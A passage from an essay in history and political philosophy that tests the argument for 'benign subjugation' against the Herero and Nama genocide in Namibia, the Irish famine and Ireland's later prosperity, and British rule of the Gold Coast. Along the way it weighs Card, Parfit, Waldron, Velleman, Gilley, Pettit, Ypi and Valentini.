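| Unit | What counts as recovery | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Legal sovereignty | Recovered in 1990 |
| People | Land, institutions and prospects about as good as those lost | Partial at best for the Herero and Nama |
| Individual | Improvement in that person's own life | Impossible for the dead, and too late for nearly all who survived the camps |

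Counting territories is practical because sovereignty has a date that historians rarely dispute. Sovereignty also matters in itself, since in Namibia it ended apartheid and created a government that could press Germany for an apology. But each territory counts only once, however many peoples live there. If every Herero had died in the Omaheke, Namibia would still have become independent in 1990 and would still count as a recovery.

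Counting peoples is closer to what someone means by "they recovered", and it would show the difference between the Ovambo and the Herero. But it requires deciding who belongs to a people and what that people must regain to count as recovered. The Herero governed themselves before 1884, but no group that makes up 6% of a democracy can expect to govern it, and being a minority is not the same as being subjugated. Herero and Nama citizens can vote, stand for parliament and help to remove a government, none of which they could do under Germany or South Africa. Independence ended their subjugation too, but it did not return what the conquerors had taken.

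The best way to judge whether a period was a catastrophe is to look at what happened to individuals, because they are the ones who starve or lose their children. This also keeps a historian from offsetting a death in 1905 with a birth in 1985. But a record of each person's health, income and freedom could omit the loss of things people can only have together, such as a language or a community's way of burying its dead.

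The choice of unit also changes any base rate that someone calculates from colonial history.

### Claudia Card's account of social death

Some losses fall on individuals only because they belong to a group. In *Genocide and Social Death*, the American philosopher Claudia Card (2003) called the relationships that such losses destroy "social vitality". These relationships connect people with their contemporaries and with earlier and later generations, and give them an identity that makes their lives meaningful. Card thought social death, the loss of this vitality, was the central evil of genocide and what distinguishes it from other mass murder.

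On Card's account, a state can commit genocide without killing anyone. It can destroy a group's social life by sterilising its members, or by taking away their children and raising them as something else. Card also borrowed the term "natal alienation" from the sociologist Orlando Patterson's work on slavery. People are natally alienated when being born into a condition such as hereditary slavery cuts them off from their ancestors' traditions and even from their own kin.

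Much of what Germany did to the Herero fits this description. The camps were often hundreds of kilometres from the prisoners' homes. After the camps closed, the authorities scattered the survivors among settlers' farms. Cattle were central to Herero culture as well as to their livelihood, so the ban on owning them harmed both.

Philosophers have disagreed about whether a culture's survival refutes the claim of social death. Laurence Thomas argued that the Holocaust did not natally alienate Jews, because the central traditions of Judaism endured. Card replied that this was the wrong test, because a survivor whose family and village were gone might remember the traditions perfectly well but have no one to practise them with. She conceded that descendants of enslaved Africans are probably more cut off from their ancestors' cultures than Holocaust survivors are from Judaism, and that many survivors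 suffered social death only to a degree and for a time.

*Social death and the loss of a ‘world’* (2017) draws on interviews with people from Darfur and the Nuba Mountains in Sudan and finds that her concept captures the depth of the harm to survivors. But everyone interviewed was living in Britain or the United States, and exile itself cuts people off from their communities. The study is therefore weaker evidence about survivors who stayed, as most of the surviving Herero and Nama did.

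### Identities that people rebuilt

The German official history of the war declared that the Herero had ceased to exist as a tribe, but they soon proved it wrong. Maharero died in exile, and his funeral at Okahandja in August 1923 was the first mass gathering of the Herero since the war. They still commemorate it every year, when associations in uniforms that partly imitate those of the German troops parade past the graves of Herero chiefs. The Nama hold a festival for Witbooi, who died fighting the Germans in 1905. Kössler interprets such occasions as ways for communities to renew themselves as well as remember. Otjiherero, the Herero language, has about 250,000 speakers.

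A critic of Card could go further and deny that there was ever a fixed identity to restore. The historian Jan-Bart Gewald has written that scholars had to considerably revise their views of how Namibia's ethnic groups arrived and formed. By 1904 the Herero had already changed through contact with missionaries, traders and guns. If every people is always changing, change alone doesn't show that a people has been damaged.

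This reply is persuasive against the claim that the Herero are socially dead today. They have leaders, ceremonies and a language, and have campaigned for decades for recognition of the genocide, as *Imperial Germany and the Herero of Southern Africa* describes. The reply is less persuasive as evidence that they have fully recovered. Peoples do change, but the Herero did not choose to lose most of their relatives, herds and land in four years. A family that holds ceremonies at an ancestor's grave may still need a farmer's permission to reach it.

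A people can survive, and even rebuild its common life, without recovering everything that mattered. How far the Herero have recovered depends partly on how they would have fared without German rule, which nobody can know. They might have lost land to another empire. Present-day Herero have schools and medicine that their ancestors lacked, but so do other Namibians, including groups that did not lose most of their people.

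According to the historian Matthias Häussler, the deputy governor at the time, Hans Tecklenburg, regretted the losses in the camps but believed that the Herero's high fertility would restore their numbers. Their numbers did recover. But Tecklenburg was one of the officials who kept people in those camps, and the prospect of recovery did not justify letting them die.

### The joint declaration with Germany

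Germany and Namibia began formal negotiations in 2015, and their envoys initialled a joint declaration in May 2021. Germany accepts in the declaration that the atrocities "from today's perspective would be called genocide" and that it has a moral, historical and political duty to apologise. Germany also promises 1.05 billion euros for development over up to 30 years and 50 million for remembrance, research and reconciliation. If all of this went to the Herero and Nama now in Namibia, it would come to about 4,000 euros each.

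The declaration avoids the word "reparations" and says that the payments settle all financial aspects of the past. Germany denies any legal liability. It argues that the 1948 Genocide Convention does not apply to earlier events, as Al Jazeera reports.

The descendants' main organisations, the Ovaherero Traditional Authority and the Nama Traditional Leaders Association, rejected the text. Some descendants called the offer "the joke of the century", according to allAfrica's *Namibia*. Neither organisation took part in the negotiations. DT Next argues that this violated the United Nations declaration on Indigenous rights, which both governments had supported. The declaration lets Indigenous peoples choose their own representatives in such decisions. The Damara and San, whom German forces also killed, were also excluded.

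Namibia's government could reply that it is democratically elected and that it set up chiefs' forums to advise it. But most of its voters live in regions that the genocide affected less. The dispute is again partly about whether to consider the country as a whole or the peoples within it, because Germany negotiated with the Namibian state, while the people who say Germany owes them a debt are Herero and Nama.

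Both cabinets approved an amended text in late 2024, but by January 2026 no money had reached the descendants, as taz's *Genozidgedenken in Namibia* reports. In April President Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah said she expected to conclude the matter before the end of the year. A month later a Namibian parliamentary delegation complained in Berlin that the talks involved only the two governments.

In October the German parliament debated an opposition motion to recognise the genocide unambiguously and to take measures beyond development aid. *Germany's Colonial Reckoning Returns to the Bundestag* (Jaura, 2026) describes Herero and Nama leaders watching from the gallery. One was Daniel Frederick, whose great-grandfather Cornelius died in the camp on Shark Island, off the Namibian coast.

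The declaration was still unsigned on 1 December 2026, according to *Namibia Sets Terms for German Apology* (2026), an article by The Rio Times' automated newsroom. The day before, Vice President Lucia Witbooi had told a meeting of chiefs that Namibia had negotiated the payment period down to 23 years and included descendants living abroad. It was unclear whether the total payment had changed. Lawyers were checking the text, parliament would then vote on it, and Namibia would invite the German president to apologise only after the vote. One assembly of chiefs had petitioned parliament to suspend the process and hold public hearings, and a separate High Court case was challenging the declaration's legality.

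## Ireland: whether later prosperity can make up for earlier deaths

A defender of the argument for benign subjugation might say that the Congo, India and Namibia are unfair tests. Incomes in the Congo are lower than at independence, India is still far poorer than western Europe, and the Herero and Nama never got most of their land back. Ireland has done much better, so if later gains can ever outweigh earlier deaths, they should do so there. About an eighth of its people died in the famine of 1845–52, under a government in London, and it is now one of the richest countries in Europe.

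### The famine of 1845–52

Potato blight reached Ireland in the autumn of 1845. It destroyed about a third of that year's crop, nearly all of the 1846 crop and, after a respite in 1847, most of the 1848 crop. About three million of the poorest Irish lived on almost nothing but potatoes, as the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda explains in *Ireland's Great Famine*. A man among them ate 4 to 5 kilos a day, and when the crop failed he had no cheaper food to turn to. Blight struck much of Europe in the 1840s and raised death rates in the Low Countries and parts of Germany, but far less than in Ireland.

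The British government first offered the poor jobs on public works. In the spring of 1847 the works employed 700,000 people, one in twelve of the population, but wages were too low and the work exposed hungry, badly clothed men to harsh weather. Soup kitchens then fed up to three million people a day, and deaths seem to have fallen while they operated. When food prices dropped that summer, ministers decided that the famine was now a local problem and left relief mainly to the workhouses, at Irish taxpayers' expense. About a quarter of the excess deaths happened in workhouses. Anyone with more than a quarter of an acre had to give up the land before receiving help.

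Some policymakers believed God had sent the blight to cure Irish overpopulation. Ó Gráda warns against judging them without considering the size of the disaster, but he thinks their obsession with saving money must have raised the death rate. They had fed three million people a day and then stopped, so it is hard to blame every later death on the blight.

Ó Gráda puts the famine's death toll at about one million and calls this an "informed guess". Ireland did not yet register deaths, so most of the evidence comes from surviving relatives' memories, and in many homes everyone had died or left. The figure excludes births that never happened and emigrants who died abroad. EBSCO's *Great Irish Famine* gives 700,000 to 1 million. Some western counties lost a quarter of their people, while Down and Wexford, on the east coast, lost hardly any. Estimates of emigration range from at least 1.25 million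 (NYU) to 1.75 million (EBSCO). Most emigrants went to North America.

### The dispute over whether Ireland was a colony

Historians disagree about whether Ireland was a colony. Unlike India or any African colony, it had about a hundred seats in the parliament in London. Irishmen also helped conquer and govern the rest of the empire. On the other hand, English governments confiscated most Catholic-owned land in the seventeenth century and gave much of it to Protestant settlers. Even after the union of 1801, the British government appointed a viceroy to run the country.

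The famine offers evidence for both views. Parliament debated Irish relief at length and spent public money on it, but in 1847 ministers made Ireland, rather than the whole kingdom, pay for relief in places like Mayo. Irish voters could not remove those ministers, whichever view is right.

### Income and population since independence

In 1922, after a guerrilla war, 26 of Ireland's 32 counties became independent as the Irish Free State. The other six stayed in the United Kingdom as Northern Ireland. The new state remained fairly poor for decades, and so many people left that its population was lower in 1961 than at independence. Its fastest growth came in the 1990s, about 140 years after the famine.

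Gross domestic product (GDP) greatly exaggerates how rich the Irish are, because foreign companies record huge profits in Ireland that go to owners elsewhere. The Irish Times' *Domestic economy grew by almost 5% last year* (2026) notes that this also makes GDP an unreliable gauge of Irish growth. Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) therefore also publishes modified gross national income, or GNI*, which removes most of this distortion. The table shows the calculation for 2025, using preliminary figures from the CSO's *Annual National Accounts 2025* (2026).

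| Step | Billion euros |
|---|---|
| Gross domestic product | 602.4 |
| Net income paid abroad, largely multinationals' profits | −173.0 |
| EU subsidies, less EU taxes | +0.6 |
| Income of companies that moved their headquarters to Ireland | −16.3 |
| Depreciation on imported research and intellectual property | −69.4 |
| Depreciation on leased aircraft | −10.3 |
| Modified gross national income | 334.0 |

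The adjustments lower the figure per head from €110,365 to €61,183. Ireland is a rich country even by the lower figure, whereas in 1845 its income per head was about half that of the rest of the United Kingdom.

Its population has not recovered in the same way. The 1841 census counted 8,175,124 people on the island. History Ireland's *The 1841 census* mentions claims that this was a serious undercount, since many people were reluctant to give their details to the local constable. In 2022 the island had 7.1 million people, its first total above 7 million in more than 170 years, according to CSO and NISRA's *Ireland and Northern Ireland* (2025). The next table uses later estimates from CSO's *Population and Migration Estimates, April 2026* (2026) and NISRA's *Population in Northern Ireland continues to grow* (2025). The northern figure for 1841 comes from Russell's *A Demographic Portrait of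 Northern Ireland* (2026), and the figure for the other 26 counties is the island's total minus the northern figure.

| Area | 1841 | Latest estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 counties, now the Republic | 6.53 million | 5.53 million (2026) | −15% |
| Six counties, now Northern Ireland | 1.65 million | 1.93 million (2024) | +17% |
| Whole island | 8.18 million | 7.45 million | −9% |

Great Britain's population has more than tripled since 1841. The part of Ireland that became independent still has fewer people than it did then, while the part that stayed in the union has more. Much of this difference arose before independence. Industry around Belfast gave northerners a reason to stay, and the 26 counties had already lost more than half of their people by 1926.

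### The offset argument in numbers

According to the offset argument, the famine was terrible for those who died, but gains to later people have more than made up for it. In an invented example, one million people die and each loses 40 years of life, for a total loss of 40 million life-years. Five million later people then each live ten years longer, a gain of 50 million. The net gain is 10 million life-years. Ten years is a modest assumption, since life expectancy in Ireland has roughly doubled since the 1840s.

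To subtract one figure from the other, the defender must assume that the famine, or foreign rule, caused the gain. It would have to have caused at least 80% of the 50 million life-years gained to make up for the 40 million lost. This is hard to believe, because life expectancy has also roughly doubled in Denmark and the Netherlands, which had neither British rule nor a famine on Ireland's scale.

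Ó Gráda reports that survivors of the famine had higher living standards, partly because labour was scarcer and workers could bargain for more. Emigration also made labour scarcer, and most of those who fled arrived safely, so this benefit did not require a million deaths. He argues that fewer people would have died if the authorities had spent more on subsidised passages.

British rule is a more plausible cause of Irish prosperity than the famine is. Most Irish people speak English because of British rule, and the language helps to attract American companies. But the Dutch, who learned English at school, attract such companies too. Nobody can observe an Ireland that Britain never ruled, so any estimate of c is as uncertain as the comparisons for India.

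The sum also has no natural limit on how many later generations it counts, so if a country lasts long enough, later gains could offset almost any massacre in its past. If each later generation gains 50 million life-years, four generations gain 200 million. That would offset the deaths of five million people, well over half of Ireland's population in 1841.

### Gains to some and losses to others

The defender must also assume that gains to some people can make up for losses to others. It is common sense that later gains can make up for earlier losses within one life, as when a woman has a painful operation at 30 so that she can have ten more healthy years at 60. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that utilitarians, who judge actions and institutions by total well-being, extend this reasoning to a whole society as if its members were one person. He wrote that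 utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

Robert Nozick made a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that there are only individuals, and no social entity that could accept a sacrifice for its own later good, so when a government sacrifices one person for others, that person loses and the others gain. Nozick also held that full compensation leaves the person who suffered a loss no worse off than they would have been without it. A labourer who starved in County Clare in 1850 got nothing from the boom of the 1990s, so other people's extra years, though a gain, do not compensate him.

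Rawls and Nozick were mainly concerned with how institutions may treat people. An aggregationist, who thinks that benefits and harms to different people can be added together, may reply that governments could hardly function without doing this. A health minister may be right to approve a vaccine that will kill ten people and save ten thousand, even though this does not compensate the ten. Derek Parfit added another reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that a person's identity over time consists only in physical and psychological connections, many of which weaken over the years. If so, the boundaries between lives are shallower than most people assume, and they may matter less in adding up gains and losses.

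The vaccine example is persuasive only because no safer vaccine is available. The next table applies the aggregationist's method to the invented figures.

| Invented history | Balance in life-years |
|---|---|
| Famine, no later gain | −40 million |
| No famine, no later gain | 0 |
| Famine, then the later gain | +10 million |
| No famine, but the same later gain | +50 million |

The defender gets a balance of +10 million by comparing a famine followed by prosperity with a history that has neither. If the prosperity would have come anyway, preventing the famine would have been worth 40 million life-years. An aggregationist in 1847 therefore had a very strong reason to keep the soup kitchens open, and would have no grounds for calling the outcome benign.

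### Descendants who would not otherwise have existed

Parfit also described what he called the non-identity problem, which faces people who claim compensation as descendants. Every person grew from one particular egg and sperm, so parents who had conceived a month later would have had a different child. The famine changed whom people married, where they lived and when they had children. After five or six generations, probably nobody now living in Ireland would have existed without it, so an Irishwoman today cannot easily say that the famine made her worse off.

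She could reply that the government owed a debt to her great-great-grandmother and that she has inherited the claim. She could also complain of wrongs committed since her birth, such as a government's continuing refusal to make amends. These replies have difficulties of their own, partly because the original wrongdoers and victims are dead. Garner (2024) observes in *A troubled inheritance* that this complicates the question of who owes what to whom.

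The non-identity problem does not undermine the claim that the famine harmed the people who died in it. Nearly all of them were alive before the blight arrived, so they would have existed without the famine, and most would have lived longer. The exceptions are babies conceived during the famine.

The problem does affect the offset argument. If today's five million Irish people would not have existed without the famine, the famine cannot have given them ten more years of life than they would otherwise have had. A defender of the argument can still claim that the famine led to more life-years overall. But the famine made those five million people better off only if bringing someone into existence benefits that person, and philosophers disagree about whether it does.

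### Waldron on superseding historic injustice

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raised a different doubt about old claims in "Superseding Historic Injustice" (1992), arguing that circumstances can change so much that the present demands of justice override those arising from a past wrong. Harrison (2021) explains in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* that Waldron applied this argument to land that white settlers had wrongfully taken from the Maori in New Zealand.

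Waldron illustrated it with an example in which several groups each have their own waterhole in dry country. One group starts using another's without permission, which is unjust while everyone has enough water. Then all the other waterholes dry up. The intruders now have a right to share the remaining one, even though they were wrong to start using it.

Suppose a landlord in Ireland evicted a family in 1848, and their great-great-grandson now wants the farm back. Another family has worked it for a century, having bought it under the land laws that turned most Irish tenants into owners in the decades around independence. Waldron's thesis may well favour the current owners, but it does not imply that the landlord did no wrong or that the eviction did no harm.

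Critics think even the limited thesis needs further limits. In *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, Patton argues that Waldron shows only that an unjust distribution of property may become just under certain conditions, and doubts that colonised Australia meets those conditions. Harrison distinguishes restitution, which means giving back what someone took, from reparation for the wrong of taking it. On this view, changed circumstances may override a claim to restitution but not to reparation. Waldron accepts that supersession can be a matter of degree.

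These philosophers are arguing about what living people may keep or demand. An injustice must have occurred before anything can supersede the claims it created, so Waldron's thesis can't help someone deny that the past was a catastrophe.

### Velleman on redeeming earlier suffering

The defender could more promisingly argue that later events can change the significance of earlier ones. The philosopher J. David Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* that the value of a life depends on the order of its events as well as on how good or bad each moment is. He compares two lives, one that begins in deprivation and improves, and another that begins well and declines. Most people would think the improving life better, even if the good and bad moments in each add up to the same total.

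*Narrative and Personal Good* (National Humanities Center, 2010) quotes Velleman's explanation that later events "alter the meaning of earlier events". Course notes from MIT reproduce his example of two lives that each include ten years of marital strife, followed by contentment. The person regards those years as a dead loss in one life and as the foundation of later happiness in the other. Velleman says that the bad years are just as bad in both lives, but that the second life redeems them.

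Even within one life, redemption changes how much suffering takes away from the life as a whole, but the suffering is just as bad while it lasts. Redemption could matter a great deal to a survivor who lost her parents in the famine, emigrated as a child and built a good life in Boston.

Velleman's idea is much harder to apply to a nation. People do tell Ireland's history as a story, and Ó Gráda notes that memories of the famine influenced politics in both Ireland and Irish America. But the people who suffered in the famine were not the ones who enjoyed the boom of the 1990s, whereas in the marriage example the same person suffers and is later content.

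Later events might still redeem some deaths by fulfilling something the dead person cared about. The rebels whom Britain executed after the Easter Rising of 1916 had risked their lives for independence, and its arrival six years later arguably gave their deaths the purpose they had wanted. A mother who starved because she gave her food to her son may have died less pointlessly if he survived. But most people who starved in 1847 had no aim that a stranger's income in 2025 could fulfil. They wanted food and wanted their children to live, and the young were among the most likely to die, as in most famines.

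## The Gold Coast: foreign rule under which living standards rose

In Ireland, the people who enjoyed the later prosperity were not the ones who had starved. The Gold Coast, the British colony in West Africa that became Ghana, is a harder case because living standards rose under foreign rule, within the lifetimes of many of its subjects. No famine or campaign of extermination killed a large share of the colony's population.

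### From the Asante wars to independence

Britain took the territory in pieces. In 1874 its troops and their coastal African allies invaded Asante, a powerful kingdom in the inland forest, and burned its capital, Kumasi. Later that year Britain made the coast a colony. Asante had a revolution in 1883 and a civil war that lasted until 1888. British troops occupied Kumasi in 1896 and sent the king, Prempeh, into exile. Officials then requisitioned forced labour, and in 1900 the governor demanded the Golden Stool, the symbol of the Asante nation. Kumasi revolted, and Britain crushed the revolt and annexed the kingdom. The savanna further north became a protectorate called the Northern Territories. By 1913 the governor could report that the whole territory was pacified, according to Killingray's *Repercussions of World War I in the Gold Coast*.

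British officials held a majority in the colony's legislative council until 1946. In 1948, police in Accra fired on a march of war veterans, and 29 people died in the shooting and the riots that followed. Britain then gave way quickly. Kwame Nkrumah's party won the election of 1951 while he was in prison, and he led Ghana to independence in 1957.

### Cocoa on African land

Gold Coast farmers exported no cocoa in 1890, but by 1910–11 they exported more than the farmers of any other country. *Heights and Development in a Cash-Crop Colony* (Moradi, Austin and Baten, 2013) cites an estimate that income per head grew by 1.8% a year between 1891 and 1911, more than 40% in total.

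Africans owned the farms. They took the risk of planting an unfamiliar tree that bears nothing for several years, and they outcompeted the Europeans who tried to grow it. They also planted much faster than the colony's agriculture department wanted. The government mainly contributed peace, railways that cut transport costs, and courts that upheld a farmer's right to the trees he had planted, whichever chief owned the land. The government collected no direct tax until the industry was long established. In the Congo, Leopold claimed the rubber vines for his state at about the time these farmers started planting.

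The government also suppressed slave raiding, which had grown much worse in the north from the 1860s, though it did not prohibit slave-holding in Ashanti and the Northern Territories until 1908. Missionaries opened schools, mainly in the south. In 1900 the few health facilities were on the coast and mostly served Europeans, but by 1930 hospitals and dispensaries for Africans had spread across the country. Medical staff gave more than 400,000 vaccinations that year in a population of about three million. Even so, in six of the main towns, three children in ten died before the age of five.

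### Evidence from soldiers' heights

Moradi and colleagues measured living standards by height, because export figures cannot show whether ordinary people ate better. Children who eat too little or are often ill grow less, and they rarely make up all the growth they missed in their first years. A generation's average adult height therefore reflects how well it ate and how healthy it was in childhood. Genes matter little in comparisons of one population over time. In a study the economists cite, ten-year-old girls at an expensive international school in Accra were as tall as American girls, and six centimetres taller than girls at the city's state schools.

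The economists used colonial army records of the heights of more than 14,000 recruits, all men born in what is now Ghana between 1875 and 1935. The sample was not random, because in peacetime the army turned away short men and took mostly northerners. During the two world wars it lowered its standards and recruited from most districts roughly in proportion to their population. The economists adjusted for the missing short men and gave more weight to underrepresented groups, but they could not correct for social class in the same way.

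Their firmest result comes from comparing the recruits of the two wars, with the equation

H = a + bT + cX + d(T × X) + controls

In this equation, H is a man's height, and T is 1 for a recruit of the Second World War and 0 for one of the First. X is a feature of his birthplace, such as how much cocoa farmers grew nearby. The rise in height is b where X is zero, and d is the additional rise where X is present. The controls are age and ethnic group.

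Height rose by 0.6 to 1 inch (1.5 to 2.5 cm) between the two groups. It rose by a further 0.4 inches for every 100 tons of cocoa grown within two kilometres of a man's birthplace. Men from towns of more than 5,000 people were taller than average in the First World War but later lost about half that advantage. A nearby hospital or dispensary made no measurable difference.

The trends by region are less certain.

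| Region | Men born 1880–1900 | Men born in the following two decades | Men born around 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Coast Colony (the south) | No change | Up about 1.5 cm, then no change | No change |
| Ashanti | Shorter | Up about 2.4 cm | Down about 1 cm |
| Northern Territories | Taller | Taller, by an uncertain amount | Still rising |

In the two southern regions, the changes are small compared with the margins of error. In the north, the data imply a rise of 3 cm in one decade, which the economists themselves call implausible. They suspect that it reflects the army's preference for men who were five feet eight. The study is also a working paper that had no peer review.

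Northerners were taller than southerners throughout, although the south was richer. A 1940 nutrition report attributed this to childhood diet, since northern children ate millet and raw groundnuts while forest children ate mostly plantain. Height is therefore a poor guide to which region was richer, but it can still show change within each region.

Some of the later gains were recovery from war. The Asante born in the 1880s and 1890s grew up after a British invasion, during a civil war or under military occupation, so starting the comparison with them makes the following decades look better. In the north, part of the improvement may have been a return to conditions that existed before the worst of the slave raiding.

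Moradi and colleagues warn that changes under colonial rule did not necessarily happen because of it. They credit the government with ending slave raids and prohibiting slavery, but think Africans were the main agents of economic change. Their height results fit this view better than an explanation based on British medicine. Cocoa money also reached the north through the wages of migrants working on southern farms.

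Heights kept rising for a time after independence. Women born in the late 1960s were 1.6 cm taller than those born in the early 1950s, and the trend reversed only among children born in the early 1970s. Income per head fell by 3.4% a year between 1973 and 1983. A defender of colonial rule can fairly say that Ghanaians were physically better off under the British than during that crisis, but the crisis began 16 years after the British left and followed two military coups.

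### Forced labour in the north

The north had no cocoa and few other exports, and officials regarded its young men as labour for the south. *Forced Labour in British West Africa* (2009) documents that the government recruited northerners for privately owned gold mines at various times between 1906 and 1924, because local people were reluctant to work underground. It was also recruiting for public works, a practice barely distinguishable from forced labour. Officials usually worked through the chiefs, according to *Bargain of Collaboration*. The government also made people build roads in the north without pay and sent northerners south to build railways and a port.

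Coercion of this kind was nearly universal in colonial Africa. Pont Cháfer's *From Forced to Voluntary Labour in Rural Africa* describes forced labour as central to public infrastructure across the continent's colonies. *Financing the African Colonial State* (2018) values the unpaid work that French colonies demanded as tax, and finds that this work was the largest part of the early budget in most of them. Those figures cover only French Africa, but the Gold Coast also used forced labour, despite its cocoa revenue.

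The army also conscripted men. During the First World War, the British pressured chiefs, who forced men to enlist. During the Second, the British set quotas for each district.

### Colonial investments that lasted

Some colonial investments, including some that used forced labour, had lasting benefits. In the nineteenth century the Dutch forced villagers on Java to grow sugar cane and built factories to process it. The economists Melissa Dell and Benjamin Olken found that areas near the old factory sites are still more industrial, better educated and better off than otherwise similar places. Villages that had to grow the cane also have more schooling and manufacturing. In the Congo, people in the former rubber concessions are poorer than their neighbours. One likely reason is that the rubber companies collected wild rubber and built little, while the Dutch built factories and roads that other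 businesses could use.

Dell and Olken compared places within Java, all of which the Dutch ruled, so their results show the effect of sugar factories rather than of Dutch rule. The villagers who benefit today are also not the ones the Dutch forced to cut cane, which raises the same difficulty as Irish prosperity did.

### Gilley's and Biggar's defence

The best-known recent defence of colonialism is *The Case for Colonialism* (2017) by Bruce Gilley, a political scientist at Portland State University. An academic journal published the article, then withdrew it after thousands of academics protested and the editor received threats of violence. Gilley argues that Western colonialism between the early nineteenth and mid-twentieth centuries was beneficial and legitimate in most places.

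He compares colonial rule with what would otherwise have happened, which for many peoples was rule by local despots or slave raiders. The benefits he lists include schools, public health and the abolition of slavery. As evidence that colonial rule was legitimate, he cites the millions who moved towards colonial towns, sent their children to colonial schools and joined colonial armies. He adds that a few thousand Europeans could hardly have governed such large populations without wide acceptance. He quotes Alan Burns, the wartime governor of the Gold Coast, who wrote that little would have stopped its people from pushing the British into the sea, yet thousands came forward to fight for them.

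Nigel Biggar, a theologian and ethicist at Oxford, makes a more cautious defence of the British Empire in *Colonialism: A Moral Reckoning* (2023). He accepts that it did grave wrongs, including slavery and the unjust seizure of land, but denies that racism, greed or violence was essential to it. He gives great weight to Britain's long campaign against slavery after 1807. He also argues that no one can add up the empire's goods and evils, because they are too different in kind. He thinks historians should instead ask what officials intended, what they could have known and whether their use of force was proportionate.

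In the Gold Coast, this defence is strongest for the people whom slave raiders would otherwise have captured. For a family in the northern savanna in 1895, a distant British governor may well have been better than any other ruler it was likely to get. Britain's mixed motives for ending the raids, which critics emphasize, do not reduce that benefit.

### Evidence, choice of cases and counterfactuals

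Burns's recruits are weaker evidence of consent than Gilley thinks, since the army used district quotas in that war. Even people who volunteer for a job or send their children to school may be making the best of a government they cannot change, as people also do under dictators. Cato Unbound's *Foreign Rule and Colonial Fictions* (2017) accepts that a foreign government could in theory be legitimate if both rulers and ruled considered its rules rightful, but denies that this describes the colonial record. Gilley himself says that colonial rule should return only with the consent of the colonised, which the British did not seek in Kumasi in 1896.

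Gilley's definition also leaves out many of the worst cases, including the Spanish conquest of the Americas and the settler colonies of North America and Australia. Cato Unbound's *Case Against Historical Anachronism* (2017) concedes that colonialism changed over the centuries, but points to early descriptions of its violence as reason enough not to feel nostalgic. In a reply to his critics, Gilley (2021) also excludes Leopold's Congo because it was the king's private venture, not a Belgian colony. He calls Leopold's rule the best argument for colonialism, since proper colonial government replaced it. Excluding the Congo is defensible when comparing Belgian administration with private plunder, but the argument for benign subjugation is about what happens to people who fall under a stronger power. It should therefore include the Congolese, who could not choose which kind of foreigner would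 rule them.

Gilley replies that forced labour was a fair substitute for tax in places too poor to pay in money. This argument has some merit for work on a village road that the villagers used. But it cannot justify sending men to private gold mines, and Leopold's officials had defended the rubber quotas in much the same way.

The hardest question for both sides is what would have happened without colonial rule. Gilley compares former colonies with countries such as Ethiopia, Liberia and Thailand, which had little or no colonial rule in the period he covers. But a country that kept Europeans out probably differed from its neighbours in other ways, such as its terrain or the strength of its army, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of colonial rule. The economists Leander Heldring and James Robinson, whose work Gilley praises as rigorous, considered what would plausibly have happened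 in Africa otherwise and judged that colonial rule harmed development. Gilley admits that his original article cited too little research to support its main claim. He has since compiled a bibliography of more than 500 works, but acknowledges that it lists evidence for only one side.

Cocoa could plausibly have spread on the Gold Coast without British rule, because Africans did the planting and merchants were already trading on the coast. It is harder to imagine who would have ended the slave raids or built the railways. Living standards might have risen more slowly or faster under Asante rule, and we cannot tell which from the height records.

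### Domination by a kind ruler

Suppose the defence succeeds and a foreign government made everyone it ruled better off. Philosophers disagree about whether it would still have wronged them, and if so, why.

Philip Pettit, an Irish political philosopher, argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that freedom is the absence of domination. One person dominates another when he has the power to interfere in the other's choices without any effective check, even if he never uses it. Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master may never give an unwelcome order, but the slave's good fortune depends on the master's mood, and a prudent slave will try to keep him happy. A governor whom nobody in the colony can dismiss has the same kind of power, however well he governs.

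In *What's Wrong with Colonialism*, the political philosopher Lea Ypi argues that the wrong lies in the relationship between peoples, because colonialism creates and upholds a political association that denies its members equal and reciprocal terms. It can do so at the start, when the colonisers impose the association without asking, and later, when its laws give the colonised less say. Ypi compares benign colonialism to a forced marriage. Parents who end their daughter's miserable arranged marriage and force her to marry a richer, kinder man may have improved her life, but both times they denied her a say in whom she married.

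On this view, sovereignty is neither sufficient nor necessary to end the wrong. Ypi's examples are former French colonies in Africa that are formally independent but still depend on France, and Martinique and Guadeloupe, which remain French but whose people have full political rights.

Laura Valentini, also a political philosopher, thinks this account conflates two ideas. In *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism*, she imagines Sweden peacefully taking over Canada and giving every Canadian equal rights, including the vote. Most people feel that something is wrong with this. If the wrong is that individual Canadians did not consent, then every democracy commits it, since few Swedes ever consented to be governed by Sweden. If the wrong is instead that Sweden ignored the will of Canada as a collective, then a tyranny would be wronged in the same way by a takeover that its own subjects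 welcomed. Valentini holds that groups matter morally only because of what they do for individuals.

She therefore doubts that colonialism involves any special procedural wrong. When it denies people equal status, it wrongs them in the same way as a domestic government that does so. She allows that taking over a reasonably just society may be a further wrong, perhaps because people have an interest in living under institutions they made themselves. But she thinks many colonised societies were not reasonably just, and neither were their colonisers. Asante, where people still owned slaves, would probably not count as reasonably just by her standard.

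The three accounts can be tested on invented rulers, all of them kind.

| Ruler | Pettit | Ypi | Valentini |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign governor whom the people cannot remove | Dominates them | Wrong from the start and in how it works | Wrong if people lack equal status, as under a local autocrat |
| A foreign state that takes over uninvited, then gives everyone an equal share in power | Dominates them at first, but not once they share control | Wrong in how it began, though time may supersede the injustice | Wrong at most if the society was reasonably just before |
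| A foreign governor whom the people invite but cannot later remove | Dominates them | Wrong in how it works | Wrong if people lack equal status, as under a local autocrat |

The accounts differ mainly on the second ruler, and no colony in this comparison had a ruler of that kind. The Gold Coast had the first kind of government for most of its history, and on all three accounts that government wronged its subjects even when it treated them well. Valentini's objection may show that this wrong is not unique to colonialism, but that does not make it less of a wrong.

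No one has to think it was the worst thing colonisers did, either. *What's (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism* separates what makes colonialism wrong even in its mildest form from what was most deeply wrong with it in practice. Ypi is answering the first question, and sets the massacres aside only to identify what would still be wrong without them.

### A wrong that need not be a catastrophe

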